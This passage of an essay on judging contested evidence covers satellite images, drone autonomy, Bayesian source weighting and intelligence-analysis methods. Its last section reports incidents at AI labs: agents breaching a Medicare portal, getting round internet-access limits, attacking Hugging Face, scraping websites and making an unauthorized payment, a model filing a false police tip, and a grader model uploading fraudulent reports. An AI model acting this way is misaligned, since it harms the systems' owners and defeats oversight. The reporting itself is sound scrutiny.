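Scientific American, for instance, writes that the flights found 35 turbines operating, which combines the first count with the third. The Federation of American Scientists writes that xAI was offered permits for 15 temporary turbines in 2024 and broke their terms, but the health department's reply to SELC suggests that xAI had no permit. SELC writes that xAI removed all the unpermitted turbines after SELC threatened to sue on June 17. The removal must have taken some time, because *xAI data center gets air permit to run 15 turbines* reports the count of 24 from around the time of the July permit.

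Images could not settle whether the turbines were legal. Fortune (2025) reports that officials relied on an exemption that they said let turbines run for up to 364 days without a permit. In January 2026 the federal Environmental Protection Agency said that temporary turbines above certain emission levels may still need a permit.

The dispute then moved to Southaven, Mississippi, where xAI had installed turbines to power Colossus 2. Floodlight's *We caught Elon Musk's AI company flouting EPA rules* describes thermal drone footage of unpermitted turbines running there in late January. The company said in January that it was running 27 turbines. State regulators counted 46 in May, 60 in June and 69 by July. Scientific American describes the July count as more than double the number the company had acknowledged, but also reports that 42 of the 69 had been added in 2026. That leaves 27, so the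 company's January figure may well have been accurate at the time.

Black fabric on the fence at Southaven blocks the view from the road, but not from above. Thermal images may also become easier to get. HotSat-2, a commercial satellite launched in March 2026, can record heat at a resolution of up to 3.5 meters, which is fine enough to show that a building is warm, though perhaps not to separate closely packed turbines.

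### A drone in Libya

The gap between what a picture identifies and what outsiders want to know can be even wider for weapons. In March 2021, the panel of experts that monitors the United Nations arms embargo on Libya reported that forces of the government in Tripoli had used drones in 2020 to pursue retreating troops loyal to the commander Khalifa Haftar. One of the weapons it named was the Kargu-2, a small Turkish drone that carries explosives and dives into its target. The panel called it a lethal autonomous weapon, programmed to attack without a data connection to its operator, and described this as a "fire, forget and find" capability. Many news reports suggested that a drone had hunted people on its own for the first time.

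Photographs of a drone or its wreckage can establish the model. That was enough for the panel's main purpose, because a Turkish attack drone in Libya was evidence that somebody had broken the embargo. But operators can also fly the Kargu-2 manually, and the wreckage would look the same whether a person or the software had picked the target, so a photograph is almost no evidence of which one did.

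Even proof that the drone had no data connection would not show that it chose its own target, because an operator can mark a target on a screen and let the software finish the attack after the connection fails. Investigators would need other evidence, such as a log from the drone's memory, a recording of its radio signals or testimony from the people who launched it. The panel published no such evidence about a specific attack, and it did not state that a drone acting on its own had killed anyone.

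Outsiders have learned little about the Libyan case since. In June 2021 the chief executive of STM, which makes the Kargu-2, said the drone could not select and attack a target unless an operator pressed a button. He had an obvious reason to say so, but drone makers also have a reason to exaggerate autonomy in their advertising. In Ukraine, both sides have since used drones whose software steers them through the last stretch of an attack after a person has chosen the target. This makes it more plausible that the drones in Libya attacked without a connection to an operator, but it does not show that they chose whom to attack.

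### Checking that a picture is genuine

All of these arguments depend on the picture matching its caption. The best-known guide to checking this is the *Berkeley Protocol on Digital Open Source Investigations*, which the UN human rights office and the Human Rights Center at the University of California, Berkeley, first released in 2020. It is for investigators whose findings may be used in court, but most of its checks are useful to anyone.

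**Origin.** The investigator looks for the earliest copy of the picture and for whoever made or first posted it. One account may have copied a video from another, in which case the two posts are circular reporting.

**Place.** Buildings, road layouts and hills in the picture should match satellite images or other pictures of the supposed location.

Cameras often store the time an image was taken in its file, but social media sites usually strip this out and anyone can edit it. Investigators can check a claimed date or time against the weather, construction progress and shadows in the image. If a 10-meter pole casts a 10-meter shadow on level ground, the sun is 45 degrees above the horizon. At a known place on a known date, the sun is at that height at most twice, once in the morning and once in the afternoon, and the direction of the shadow shows which.

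The investigator must also be able to show that nobody has changed the file since saving it. The protocol calls for a chain of custody, a record of everyone who has held the file and what they did with it. When saving a picture, the investigator records the web address, the time and who collected it, and calculates a hash, a short code derived from the file's contents. Changing even one pixel changes the hash. If a hash calculated later matches the original, the file hasn't been altered since it was saved, though the picture may already have been fake when the investigator saved it.

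People who repeat the details of a picture can get them wrong, even when the picture is well documented. The Federation of American Scientists dates an aerial photograph of the Memphis turbines to March 31, 2025, and credits both the photographer and the group that arranged the flight. SELC's timeline lists the flight under April 9, and Kerr's article described the pictures as satellite images. The nine-day difference would matter to someone checking whether the mayor's statement matched what was on the site that week.

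### Fakes and missing pictures

The protocol predates tools that let anyone produce a convincing picture by typing a sentence. Satellite images could already be faked. In 2021, the geographer Bo Zhao and colleagues generated images of a neighborhood in Tacoma, Washington, with features of Seattle or Beijing. Faking such images now takes far less skill, so a realistic appearance is weaker evidence than it was, and investigators have to rely more on where an image came from and how it compares with other images.

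Comparing a commercial satellite image with the public Sentinel-2 archive works best for large objects. Someone who adds a false building to the commercial image can't add it to the archive, where anyone can look up the same place. But a portable turbine would fill only one or two of Sentinel-2's ten-meter pixels, so an investigator couldn't use the archive to detect a fake image showing 35 turbines at a site that had 15. The investigator would need a second detailed image, preferably from another company.

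Fakes also make it easier to dismiss genuine pictures. When a fabricated image of an explosion near the Pentagon spread in May 2023, the local fire department quickly announced that there had been no explosion. At a closed military site, the only people who could confirm or deny what an image shows may be the ones under suspicion. A named photographer, the original files and a record of who has held them would then help to defend a genuine picture, and pictures without them would warrant caution.

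Outsiders sometimes can't get a usable image because governments or satellite companies restrict access. A 1996 US law bars American companies from selling images of Israel that are more detailed than those available from foreign companies. Regulators set the limit at two meters until 2020, then lowered it to 40 centimeters, which is still coarser than Epoch prefers for counting fans. In November 2023, the news site Semafor reported that American satellite companies were restricting or delaying images of Gaza. In March 2025, the US government temporarily stopped supplying Ukraine with commercial images.

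Restrictions like these usually cover a whole region, so the lack of a recent picture of one site is hardly evidence that its owner is hiding something. Researchers can try a company in another country, but that government may restrict images too. The Federation of American Scientists puts the price of a recent, detailed image at hundreds to several thousand dollars, so most outsiders can afford to look at a site only a few times a year, and they miss whatever happens in between.

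## Putting conflicting evidence together

Someone who has gathered leaks, denials, contracts and pictures still has to combine them into one answer. If the items are independent, Bayes' rule multiplies the odds that a claim is true by each item's likelihood ratio in turn. But the items are seldom fully independent, and a small chance of a shared mistake can matter more than the number of sources.

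### Six sources and one shared mistake

Suppose six sources would all report a claim if it were true, and each would report it with probability 0.3 if it were false. One report has a likelihood ratio of 1 ÷ 0.3, or about 3.3. If the sources are independent, the ratio for all six is

1 ÷ 0.3⁶ ≈ 1,372

This would raise a claim with prior odds of 1 to 4 to a probability of 99.7 percent.

Now add a 10 percent chance that, if the claim is false, one shared error makes all six report it. Perhaps they attended the same misleading briefing. The probability of six false reports is then 0.1 + (0.9 × 0.3⁶), or about 0.1007, and the ratio is

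1 ÷ 0.1007 ≈ 9.9

The probability that the same claim is true now rises to only 71 percent. The likelihood ratio can never exceed 10, however many sources agree, because there is at least a 10 percent chance that all of them would report the claim even if it were false.

| Sources who agree | Ratio if independent | Ratio with a 10% chance of shared error | Ratio with a 1% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
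| 1 | 3.3 | 2.7 | 3.3 |
| 2 | 11 | 5.5 | 10 |
| 3 | 37 | 8.0 | 27 |
| 6 | 1,372 | 9.9 | 93 |
| 20 | 29 billion | 10 | 100 |

A reporter with three sources could raise the ratio from 8.0 to 9.9 by finding three more. If she instead established how each of the original three got their information, and so cut the chance of a shared error to 1 percent, the ratio would rise to 27. A shared error can come from the journalist as well as from a briefing. All six officers' accounts reached readers through Abraham, so a misunderstanding on his part could have affected every one.

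In this example every source reports the claim if it is true, so extra agreement never makes the claim less likely. Real witnesses miss things, so unanimous agreement can be suspicious. *Too good to be true* (Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues, 2016) uses figures from experiments on police line-ups, in which witnesses picked out a guilty suspect 52 percent of the time and an innocent one about 13 percent. It assumes that 1 percent of line-ups are biased, for instance because only the suspect fits the description, and that 90 percent of witnesses at a biased line-up pick the suspect, guilty or not.

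If guilt and innocence are equally likely beforehand, the probability of guilt peaks at about 94 percent when three witnesses all identify the suspect, then falls as more witnesses agree. With thirteen it is about 52 percent, barely above the initial 50. That many honest but fallible witnesses would almost never all identify the culprit, so a biased line-up becomes the better explanation. Gunn and colleagues find the same reasoning in ancient Jewish law, under which a defendant went free if all the judges voted to condemn him.

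They chose the rate of bias themselves and assumed it affects every witness, so the exact percentages matter less than the rise and fall. The result suggests that minor disagreements in leaks have some value, such as the one among Abraham's officers over the limit on civilian deaths.

### When agreement raises trust in the witnesses

These calculations treat each source's error rate as known. Nobody knows the error rate of an anonymous officer, so readers have to judge the officer's reliability and the truth of the claim together. The philosophers Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann devised a model for this, which Merdes, von Sydow and Hahn explain and test in *Formal models of source reliability* (2020). In the model, a witness is either reliable and always right, or unreliable and equally likely to make the report whether or not it is true.

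Call the probability that the witness is reliable *r*, and the probability that an unreliable witness would make this particular report *a*. If the claim is true, the report comes from a reliable witness or from a lucky unreliable one. If the claim is false, it can come only from an unreliable witness. The likelihood ratio of one report is therefore

1 + *r* ÷ ((1 − *r*) × *a*)

The ratio grows as *a* shrinks, so a report that an unreliable witness would hardly ever make is strong evidence.

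Suppose two independent officers each have a 50 percent chance of being reliable. In one case, both say that staff use a certain program at night. This is 50 percent likely to be true before either officer speaks, and an unreliable officer would say it half the time. In the other case, both describe the same strange error message, which is 1 percent likely beforehand and which an unreliable officer would come up with 1 percent of the time.

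| | Night use | Strange error message |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the claim before any report | 50% | 1% |
| After one report | 75% | About 50% |
| After two reports | 90% | 99% |
| Trust in each officer after two reports | 60% | 98% |

The error message is less believable than the night use when one officer reports it, but more believable when two do. Their matching reports also make the officers themselves more believable, because two unreliable people would both invent that message only once in 10,000 times. This is good reason to take their other claims more seriously, at least about things they could observe just as well.

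An odd claim has this effect only if unreliable people seldom make it. Suppose the 1 percent claim is a popular rumour that an unreliable officer would repeat half the time. Two reports then raise its probability only to 8 percent, and trust in each officer falls from 50 percent to about 6. Philosophers have debated how much agreement on an improbable claim helps. *Too odd (not) to be true?* (Bovens, Fitelson and colleagues, 2002) defended L. Jonathan Cohen's account of corroborating testimony, and Olsson replied that the defence failed.

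The officers must also be independent. If both read the error message in the same training manual, their agreement shows at most that the manual contains it. Bovens and Hartmann's *Solving the Riddle of Coherence* therefore defines coherence, the way a story's parts fit together, by how much it raises confidence when the reports come from independent and partly reliable sources.

The model assumes that a reliable witness never errs, so it treats anyone who changes an answer as unreliable. It also doesn't allow for systematic liars, and it makes trust in a witness depend on what the reader already believes. Suppose a witness with a 50 percent chance of being reliable reports that a claim is true, and *a* is 50 percent. A reader who thought the claim 90 percent likely raises her trust in the witness to 64 percent, while one who thought it 10 percent likely lowers his to 17 percent. Merdes and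 colleagues conclude that neither this model nor a more flexible rival solves the problem of building trust in unknown sources from scratch. Both readers would do better to test the witness on a claim they can check.

### Two claims about Lavender

The same arithmetic can show which claims about Lavender depend on disputable assumptions. One claim is that Lavender rated people by how likely they were to be militants. Another is that human checks on its suggestions usually lasted seconds in the first weeks of the war.

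All the numbers in the next two tables are illustrative, since nobody has measured them. The tables give likelihood ratios for three imaginary readers who start with different prior odds and trust the sources to different degrees.

| Lavender rated people (illustrative numbers) | Sceptical reader | Middle reader | Trusting reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior odds | 1 to 4 | 1 to 2 | 1 to 1 |
| Abraham's sources describe the ratings | 3 | 6 | 9 |
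| Three people tell the Washington Post the same | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Unit 8200's head of AI describes a tool for "finding new terrorists" | 4 | 10 | 20 |
| The military and sixteen other people call it a database | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| Resulting probability | 60% | 98% | 99.8% |

All three readers keep the ratio for Abraham's sources below 10, to allow for a shared error. The sceptical reader gives the Washington Post's sources a ratio of 1 because they may be among Abraham's.

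Each reader ends up thinking the rating claim is more likely than not, but the sceptic's conclusion depends on the talk by Unit 8200's head of AI. A sceptic who thought the talk described some other tool would give it a ratio of 1 and end at 27 percent. It would therefore be most useful to investigate whether the talk described Lavender. Human Rights Watch believes it described Lavender or something very close to it.

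| Checks usually lasted seconds (illustrative numbers) | Sceptical reader | Middle reader | Trusting reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior odds | 1 to 4 | 1 to 2 | 1 to 1 |
| One officer, B., says his checks took 20 seconds | 1.5 | 2 | 4 |
| Others say the target's sex was the only required check | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Later sources describe longer and uneven checks | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Resulting probability | 7% | 44% | 91% |

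Readers who believe all of B.'s account still give it a low ratio, because a reporter was likely to hear such an account even if most officers were careful. The table has no row for the military's statement of its rules because that statement's ratio is close to 1.

The probability that checks *usually* lasted seconds ranges from 7 to 91 percent, depending on the assumptions. The claim that *some* checks lasted seconds depends much less on those assumptions, because the later accounts of uneven checking count in its favour. If the sceptical reader gives the same three rows illustrative ratios of 3, 1.5 and 2, the probability that some did is 69 percent.

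### When finding nothing counts

As with Microsoft's first review, missing evidence counts against a claim only if the search would probably have found it. If a search never raises a false alarm, finding nothing has a likelihood ratio of 1 minus the chance of detection.

Several searches can fail for the same reason, just as several sources can share the same error. Suppose ten reporters each look for records of a secret program, and each has a 50 percent chance of finding them if they exist. If the searches are independent, ten failures lower the probability that the records exist from 50 percent to about 0.1 percent. But if there is a 30 percent chance that any such records are on a classified network that none of the reporters can reach, the probability falls only to 23 percent, and an eleventh search of the same kind would lower it by almost nothing.

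No log of how long Lavender checks took has leaked, but this is very weak evidence about the checks, since the army may never have recorded the times and would have kept any log secret. The lack of testimony about strikes without human approval is more informative. The officers Abraham interviewed were willing to describe approvals that took seconds, so they are unlikely to have kept quiet about something worse that they had seen. Such strikes could still have happened in units they knew nothing about.

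### Analysis of competing hypotheses

Intelligence agencies teach a more formal way to weigh conflicting evidence, called analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH). Richards Heuer, a veteran of the CIA, designed it to stop analysts from collecting support for a favourite explanation and neglecting the others. The analyst works through eight steps:

1. List all the possible explanations.
2. List the significant evidence.
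3. Draw a table with a column for each explanation and a row for each piece of evidence, and rate how well they fit, from −2 (highly inconsistent) to 2 (highly consistent).
4. Remove evidence that doesn't help to tell the explanations apart.
5. Add up the negative ratings in each column, ignoring the positive ones. The explanation with the least against it ranks first.
6. Check whether the ranking depends on a few items that someone could read differently.
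7. Report the conclusions, including how likely the other explanations are.
8. Name future observations that would change the ranking.

Here is such a table for the checks on Lavender's suggestions, again with illustrative ratings.

| Evidence | Careful everywhere | Hurried in some units | Hurried everywhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| B. says his checks took 20 seconds | −2 | 1 | 2 |
| Later sources describe checks of three minutes to five hours | 1 | 2 | −2 |
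| Officers say checking varied between units | −2 | 2 | −2 |
| The military says its rules require a check | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Sum of negative ratings | −4 | 0 | −4 |

The last piece of evidence fits all three explanations equally well, so step 4 removes it. "Hurried in some units" ranks first, which seems right, but it does so partly because "some" is vague enough to fit almost anything. ACH favors vague explanations because it ignores supporting evidence. An explanation rated 2, 2, 2, 2 and −2 would rank below one rated 0, 0, 1, 0 and −1.

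ACH also has no step for prior odds, so its results will differ from those of Bayes' theorem when some explanations are much more likely than others beforehand (Dhami et al., 2019). It has no step for shared errors either, so an analyst could enter three newspaper versions of one leak in three separate rows.

Intelligence agencies adopted analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) with little testing. In a trial that Dhami et al. analyzed, 50 British intelligence analysts judged which of four fictional tribes a detained man belonged to. They knew each tribe's share of the population and had 12 clues, such as the languages he spoke. Half had just trained in ACH and had to use it, while the others could work as they liked.

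The four probabilities should have added up to 100 percent, but their total averaged 154 percent among analysts without ACH and 177 percent among those with it. The analysts' estimates differed from the answers given by Bayes' theorem by an average of 21 percentage points without ACH and 26 with it, a difference that could easily be chance in so small a trial. The ACH group was much better at recognizing which clues were useful, but its probabilities were no more accurate.

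The trial was not a clean comparison, because most of the ACH group used supporting evidence, which the method requires ignoring, and 80 percent of the others drew up a similar table unprompted. The clues were also unlike a leak, since they were exact percentages about a man who was certain to be telling the truth. Karvetski and Mandel (2023), in *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence*, came closer to real conditions by varying the reliability of the sources and the credibility of the information, and also found no advantage for ACH.

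Simple arithmetic after the fact did help. Adjusting each British analyst's four probabilities to add up to 100 percent cut the average error by 35 percent. Averaging the adjusted figures of all 50 analysts brought the total reduction to 61 percent. *Improving Probability Judgment in Intelligence Analysis* (Karvetski, Mandel and Irwin, 2020) compared Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH) with a method that took participants through Bayes' theorem step by step. Neither method made participants' judgments more accurate or helped them with evidence that was not independent, but adjusting and averaging their probabilities again produced large gains in accuracy.

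Outsiders can still use an ACH table to make sure they have considered rival explanations, but they shouldn't treat its totals as probabilities. Having a few people estimate the probabilities separately and then averaging their estimates would probably help more, though it can't remove an error they all share, such as believing the same false report.

### Stating the result

Once analysts have a probability, they have to express it so that readers understand it. ICD 203, the American directive that also covers how to describe sources, prescribes two sets of terms for this (ODNI, *Analytic Standards*, 2015).

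| Term | Alternative | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance | Remote | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely | Highly improbable | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | Improbable | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance | Roughly even odds | 45–55% |
| Likely | Probable | 55–80% |
| Very likely | Highly probable | 80–95% |
| Almost certain | Nearly certain | 95–99% |

Analysts who mix the two sets of terms have to add a disclaimer. No term covers 0 or 100 percent. The fixed ranges should keep one reader from taking "likely" to mean 60 percent while another takes it to mean 95. Samet found a similar problem with "fairly reliable".

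Analysts may not use the directive's probability ranges much. In The Cipher Brief's *Intelligence Reform Should Include an Updated Probability Yardstick*, a former analyst who had written and edited thousands of assessments recalls that only a tiny percentage used the framework. The article proposes four broader ranges, arguing that nobody can judge human behaviour to within five percentage points. This overstates the precision the directive requires, since five of its seven ranges are 10 to 25 points wide.

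Using standard words also doesn't make a bad estimate accurate. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025) examined over 60,000 probability estimates by nearly 2,000 national security officials from more than forty NATO allies and partners, and found widespread overconfidence. *ODNI as an analytic ombudsman* found that people scored reports against the directive's standards more consistently after basic training, but it did not test whether high-scoring reports were more often right.

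ICD 203 also separates the probability of an event from the analyst's confidence in the basis for that probability, such as the quality and quantity of the sources. A fair coin and a coin with an unknown bias both have a 50 percent chance of landing heads on the first toss, but ten heads in a row should change the estimate only for the second coin. To avoid confusion, the directive forbids putting a confidence level and a probability in the same sentence, as in "We have high confidence that an attack is likely."

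The National Intelligence University (2024), in a critique written around 2019 and released later, argued that separating probability from confidence has not worked. The same factors affect both judgments, agencies use different criteria for confidence, and analysts seem to choose "moderate" in most reports. Some combinations also make no sense. An analyst who calls an invasion almost certain but has low confidence in that judgment should have given a lower probability.

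This is a good reason to treat the two as related, but not to stop reporting both. *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision-Making* distinguishes three things that "confidence" can mean: how reliable the evidence is, how widely reasonable people's estimates vary, and how much new information could change the estimate. In its experiments, the three affected national security professionals' evaluations of decisions differently, and even inexperienced forecasters could tell them apart. Stating which one is meant would therefore be clearer than writing "moderate confidence".

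An analyst might write that Lavender very likely rated people for suspected militancy, then explain in a separate sentence that this judgment depends heavily on whether the 2023 talk described the same tool. The middle reader's estimate of 44 percent for the claim that checks usually lasted seconds counts as "unlikely" under ICD 203. That word would mislead unless the next sentence explained that the illustrative estimates ranged from 7 to 91 percent and could change greatly with records of how long checks took in a representative sample of units.

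## What outsiders have learned about frontier labs, and how

Frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, sell access to much of what they make, which makes them easier to study than armies in that respect. Anyone with an account can ask a released model the same question a thousand times and publish the answers. If a lab describes its model as good at chemistry, an outsider can test that in an afternoon, and others can repeat the test.

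Outsiders can't test a lab's computing capacity in this way, but they can estimate it from the pictures and permits that Epoch AI uses. They depend almost entirely on insiders to learn about unreleased models and internal deployment (a lab's use of its own models within the company). A lab already has the models it trained, so the remaining questions about deployment are whether staff use them, for what, and how closely anyone checks the models' work.

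Labs have published a little about how they use AI internally. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) quotes OpenAI's statement that its researchers used its coding tool, Codex, to monitor and debug the training of Codex releases. It also quotes Anthropic's statement that staff widely used its Mythos model during the later stages of the model's development. Both statements are good evidence of use, and OpenAI's includes a specific task.

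Charnock and colleagues want labs to disclose how long their models work without a person steering them, and what proportion of changes to the training process a human expert reviews. They point out that labs also use released models for sensitive internal work. Outside testing can reveal how such a model behaves, but not whether the lab lets it change training code unsupervised.

### What employees told Axios

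On November 24, 2026, Axios published the broadest leak so far about unreleased models, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026). More than two dozen sources familiar with internal debates at Anthropic and OpenAI said that both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that these have been difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in internal tests. They also said that many employees no longer believe the companies can release these models safely. Some insiders think the problem is fixable, while others want the companies to stop training new models.

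The report is better evidence of what employees believe than of whether they are right. People know their own opinions, and two dozen is a lot of sources. But "many" is vague, and Mills does not say how many of the sources work at each company. Some of her account of the debate comes from people who work at neither. The people who chose to talk may not be typical of their colleagues, as with the officers who spoke to Abraham. An anonymous staff survey would help, but neither company has published one.

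Public statements make the claim about employees' beliefs easier to accept. In September, OpenAI said that the industry had not solved alignment (getting AI systems to do what their developers intend) and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at top speed for much longer, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehavior, vows transparency*. Anthropic's alignment lead posted a similar warning that month. It would be odd if few employees shared a concern that their companies had stated publicly.

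It is harder to judge whether the employees are right. Those who ran containment tests can report the results first-hand, but others may only have heard about them. Colleagues who discuss the same results are not independent sources.

Whether a model is "safe to release" is also partly a value judgment. Two engineers might agree that a model breaks out of its test environment once in a thousand runs but disagree about whether to sell it. The researcher Mills quotes at most length predicted that models smarter than people will be able to "trick us successfully". Readers can assess that argument without knowing who made it, but it isn't a report of something the researcher saw a model do.

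Outsiders can check part of the claim about power. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open for more than 150 years, and an unreleased OpenAI model helped solve hundreds of other mathematics problems. Mathematicians can read the proofs, so nobody has to trust an anonymous source about what these models can do in mathematics.

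A proof isn't evidence of how well a lab controls its AI, though. The best public evidence on that comes from July, when OpenAI's agents, some running an unreleased model, attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The attack shows that one lab failed to contain its agents once. OpenAI has since changed its security, but outsiders can't tell how much better it now works.

The sources' motives seem mixed. Employees who own shares could lose money if a release is delayed, which makes their warnings more credible. But a story about astonishing secret models is also good publicity for the companies that own them.

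OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic replied that "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", that the hardest safety work was still ahead, and that it might slow down or hold back even at a cost. It also said it had delayed training a recent model to allow for more security.

Neither reply, as Mills reports them, denies that employees are worried or that the models were hard to contain. Anthropic did deny the story about its question to Palantir after the Maduro raid, so the lack of a denial here is some evidence for Axios's account. It supports the general picture more strongly than each detail. The headline goes further than the article by calling the models "too powerful to ever release", which the insiders who think the problem is fixable would presumably dispute.

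### An Australian breach, day by day

The best-documented incident of 2026 is an OpenAI agent's breach of an Australian government website. In November a minister released almost 100 pages of emails and text messages at a senator's request, and Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) arranged them into a timeline.

The agent's task was to research medical spending. Early on June 19, Australian time, it broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public data. Some accounts date the breach to June 18, probably because it was still June 18 in the United States. OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by August 12, after a retrospective review covering "billions" of runs. On September 10 the company emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese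 announced the breach on September 24.

The delay between breach and announcement was 97 days, and it had three parts:

- 54 days until OpenAI had documented the breach
- 29 more until it told the agency
- 14 more until the government told the public

Albanese complained that OpenAI had taken "way too long", as Kobie (2026) reported for IT Pro. OpenAI at first failed to notice the incident, then chose to wait before telling the agencies. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), the company explained that it had wanted to finish its investigation and give the agencies a detailed account, but accepted that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner.

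The government was responsible for most of the third part. OpenAI had written to an inbox for security tips from the public, and staff saw the email almost 36 hours later, during a daily check. The prime minister's office did not hear of the breach until nine days after the email. The messages also show that government staff worried that OpenAI would announce the breach before they were ready to.

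In its email, OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient-level records or personal information. This claim deserves more weight than Microsoft's "no evidence" statement about Gaza in May 2025, because OpenAI had records of its own agent's runs, while Microsoft could not open its customer's files. Services Australia also had the server and could investigate for itself. Its staff confirmed the vulnerability on September 15.

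### Traces on other people's websites

The breach might have come out even if OpenAI had kept quiet. On the day of the announcement, the research organization Transluce published evidence it had found in public records. *Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI agents had been getting around limits on their internet access by using a security service that scans web addresses for its users. In the service's records, the researchers found about 30,000 scans that agents may have made, including attempts to hack three providers of public data.

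One of the three attempts was on the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. The government's documents also describe an attempt on the institute, but they place it before the Medicare breach, whereas the scans date from June 20 and 21. Cable and colleagues may therefore have found a separate attempt. They did not find the Medicare breach itself. They saw no sign that any of the three attempts had succeeded, but their records were incomplete.

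Public records seldom show whose agent was responsible. Cable and colleagues linked two of the three attempts to a group of agents that OpenAI had already acknowledged as its own, because the targets, methods and timing matched. The attribution therefore depends partly on the company's admission. The researchers also found probable agent activity from March 2026, two months earlier than anything previously reported, and weaker signs of it from November 2025.

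Within days, Transluce's *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites* added records from a Portuguese web archive and described two failed hacking attempts, one against the US Department of Education and one against Canada's national archives. Transluce found no case of agents obtaining non-public information. Smalley (2026) reports in *OpenAI software attempted to secretly scrape data from dozens of prominent websites* that the next day Asymmetric Security, a digital forensics company, named 55 websites from which OpenAI's agents had taken data, most of it public.

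These findings may overlap, since investigators looking for the same agents could easily have used some of the same records. Transluce published its first dataset, so others can at least repeat the count. The larger limitation is that outsiders can find an agent this way only if it uses a service that keeps public records, so they would miss one that misbehaves entirely inside a lab's own systems.

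### A false tip, and 19 published cases

On July 18 an Anthropic model, Claude Haiku 4.5, filled in a form on a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders, falsely indicating that it might have information about one of them. *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (Anderson, 2026) reports that the model's task was to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected webpages. Anthropic told the police 81 days later, on October 7, according to CBS News, and published a report on October 9. The tip had gone to spam, so the police would probably never have traced it themselves.

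Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that Anthropic had already reviewed more than 141,000 records for incidents that summer. On July 30, the company disclosed that several models had gained unauthorized access to real systems during cybersecurity tests, after a misunderstanding with a testing partner left the test environment connected to the internet.

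The false tip was 12 days old by then, but it came from an ordinary web task, so a review of cybersecurity tests would probably have missed it. The agent that broke into the Medicare portal was also doing ordinary research. As in Microsoft's first review, the scope of the investigators' search limited what they could find.

OpenAI set up a public page for safety incidents after the Hugging Face attack. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) reported the first six cases under the company's new disclosure framework on September 16, along with a new internal process for reporting safety issues. By October 16 the page had 19 cases, according to *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026). The earliest was from January and most were from May or June, and OpenAI had typically taken months to discover or disclose them. In one case, a model made an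 unauthorized payment from someone else's cryptocurrency wallet on June 26, and OpenAI did not find out until September.

The latest case on the page happened on October 6 and was public within ten days. OpenAI says it now monitors all of its reinforcement learning and evaluation runs for misalignment, which may explain the faster disclosure, but one case is weak evidence of a trend. Cases that are harder to detect could also take longer to find, and those would not be on the page yet.

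A company has little reason to invent an embarrassing incident, so the 19 cases very probably happened. The true total may be higher, and the count can't be used to rank OpenAI against other labs, because a lab that never searched its records would have no cases to publish.

Outsiders can check some of the entries more easily than others. In one, an agent downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data from a government website without permission. OpenAI did not name the website and had not answered Fortune's question about it when Forlini's article appeared, so outsiders cannot ask the website's owner for its account unless the owner comes forward. In the October 6 case, a model that OpenAI uses to grade other models tried to upload fraudulent reports of its findings. Outsiders know about this case only from OpenAI.

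### Labs' figures about themselves

Labs also publish figures on how much of their own work AI does. Anthropic reported in an October securities filing that Claude wrote more than 90% of its code in September (Infobae, 2026). According to the same filing, each engineer contributed over 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024.

Anthropic produced both figures, but outsiders can check them against each other. Suppose an average engineer contributed one unit of code a day in 2024 and now contributes 45. If Claude wrote exactly 90 percent of that, people wrote the other 4.5 units, over four times an engineer's whole output in 2024. That is hard to believe if, as the company says, engineers increasingly direct and review instead of writing line by line. Claude's share would have to be about 98 percent for people to be writing no more than they did in 2024. So either "over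 90 percent" considerably understates Claude's share or the two figures count different things.

A securities filing adds some credibility because of the legal penalties at issue in the *Basic* case. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, so inventing the number would have been a serious risk. But a company can still legally choose a flattering measure and report it accurately. Anthropic sells Claude to programmers, and its own engineers' reliance on Claude is excellent advertising.

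Neither figure measures how much useful work gets done. When code takes less effort to write, people write more of it, including code they wouldn't have bothered with before. If Claude writes nine short test programs and an engineer writes the one difficult part, Claude could account for 90 percent of the contributions even though the engineer did most of the thinking.

Anthropic's estimate for research is less firm. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude, under human supervision, had led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. The estimate relied on ratings by Anthropic's own models, which might give too much credit to another model's work. "Led" can also be interpreted in many ways. The growth is more informative than the level if the raters and the definition stayed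 the same.

Anthropic's incentives are also less clear than they are for code. A high estimate impresses investors but alarms people who worry about AI systems building their successors, so the company has some reason to keep its estimate low.

Charnock and colleagues cite another Anthropic figure, an average fourfold gain in productivity among staff who used Mythos Preview. The average would be four even if nine out of ten people became twice as productive and the tenth became 22 times as productive. To interpret this figure, outsiders would need to know how much the gains varied and whether Anthropic measured people's output or asked them how productive they felt.

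METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has published an external review of the section on automated research in Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. Its reviewers can ask for evidence that isn't public. For an earlier review of an Anthropic risk report, METR received both the redacted and unredacted drafts, along with other non-public evidence in writing and in conversation. A reviewer who has read both drafts can tell readers whether the redacted passages matter, which readers can't judge from the public version.

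### What outside testers could see

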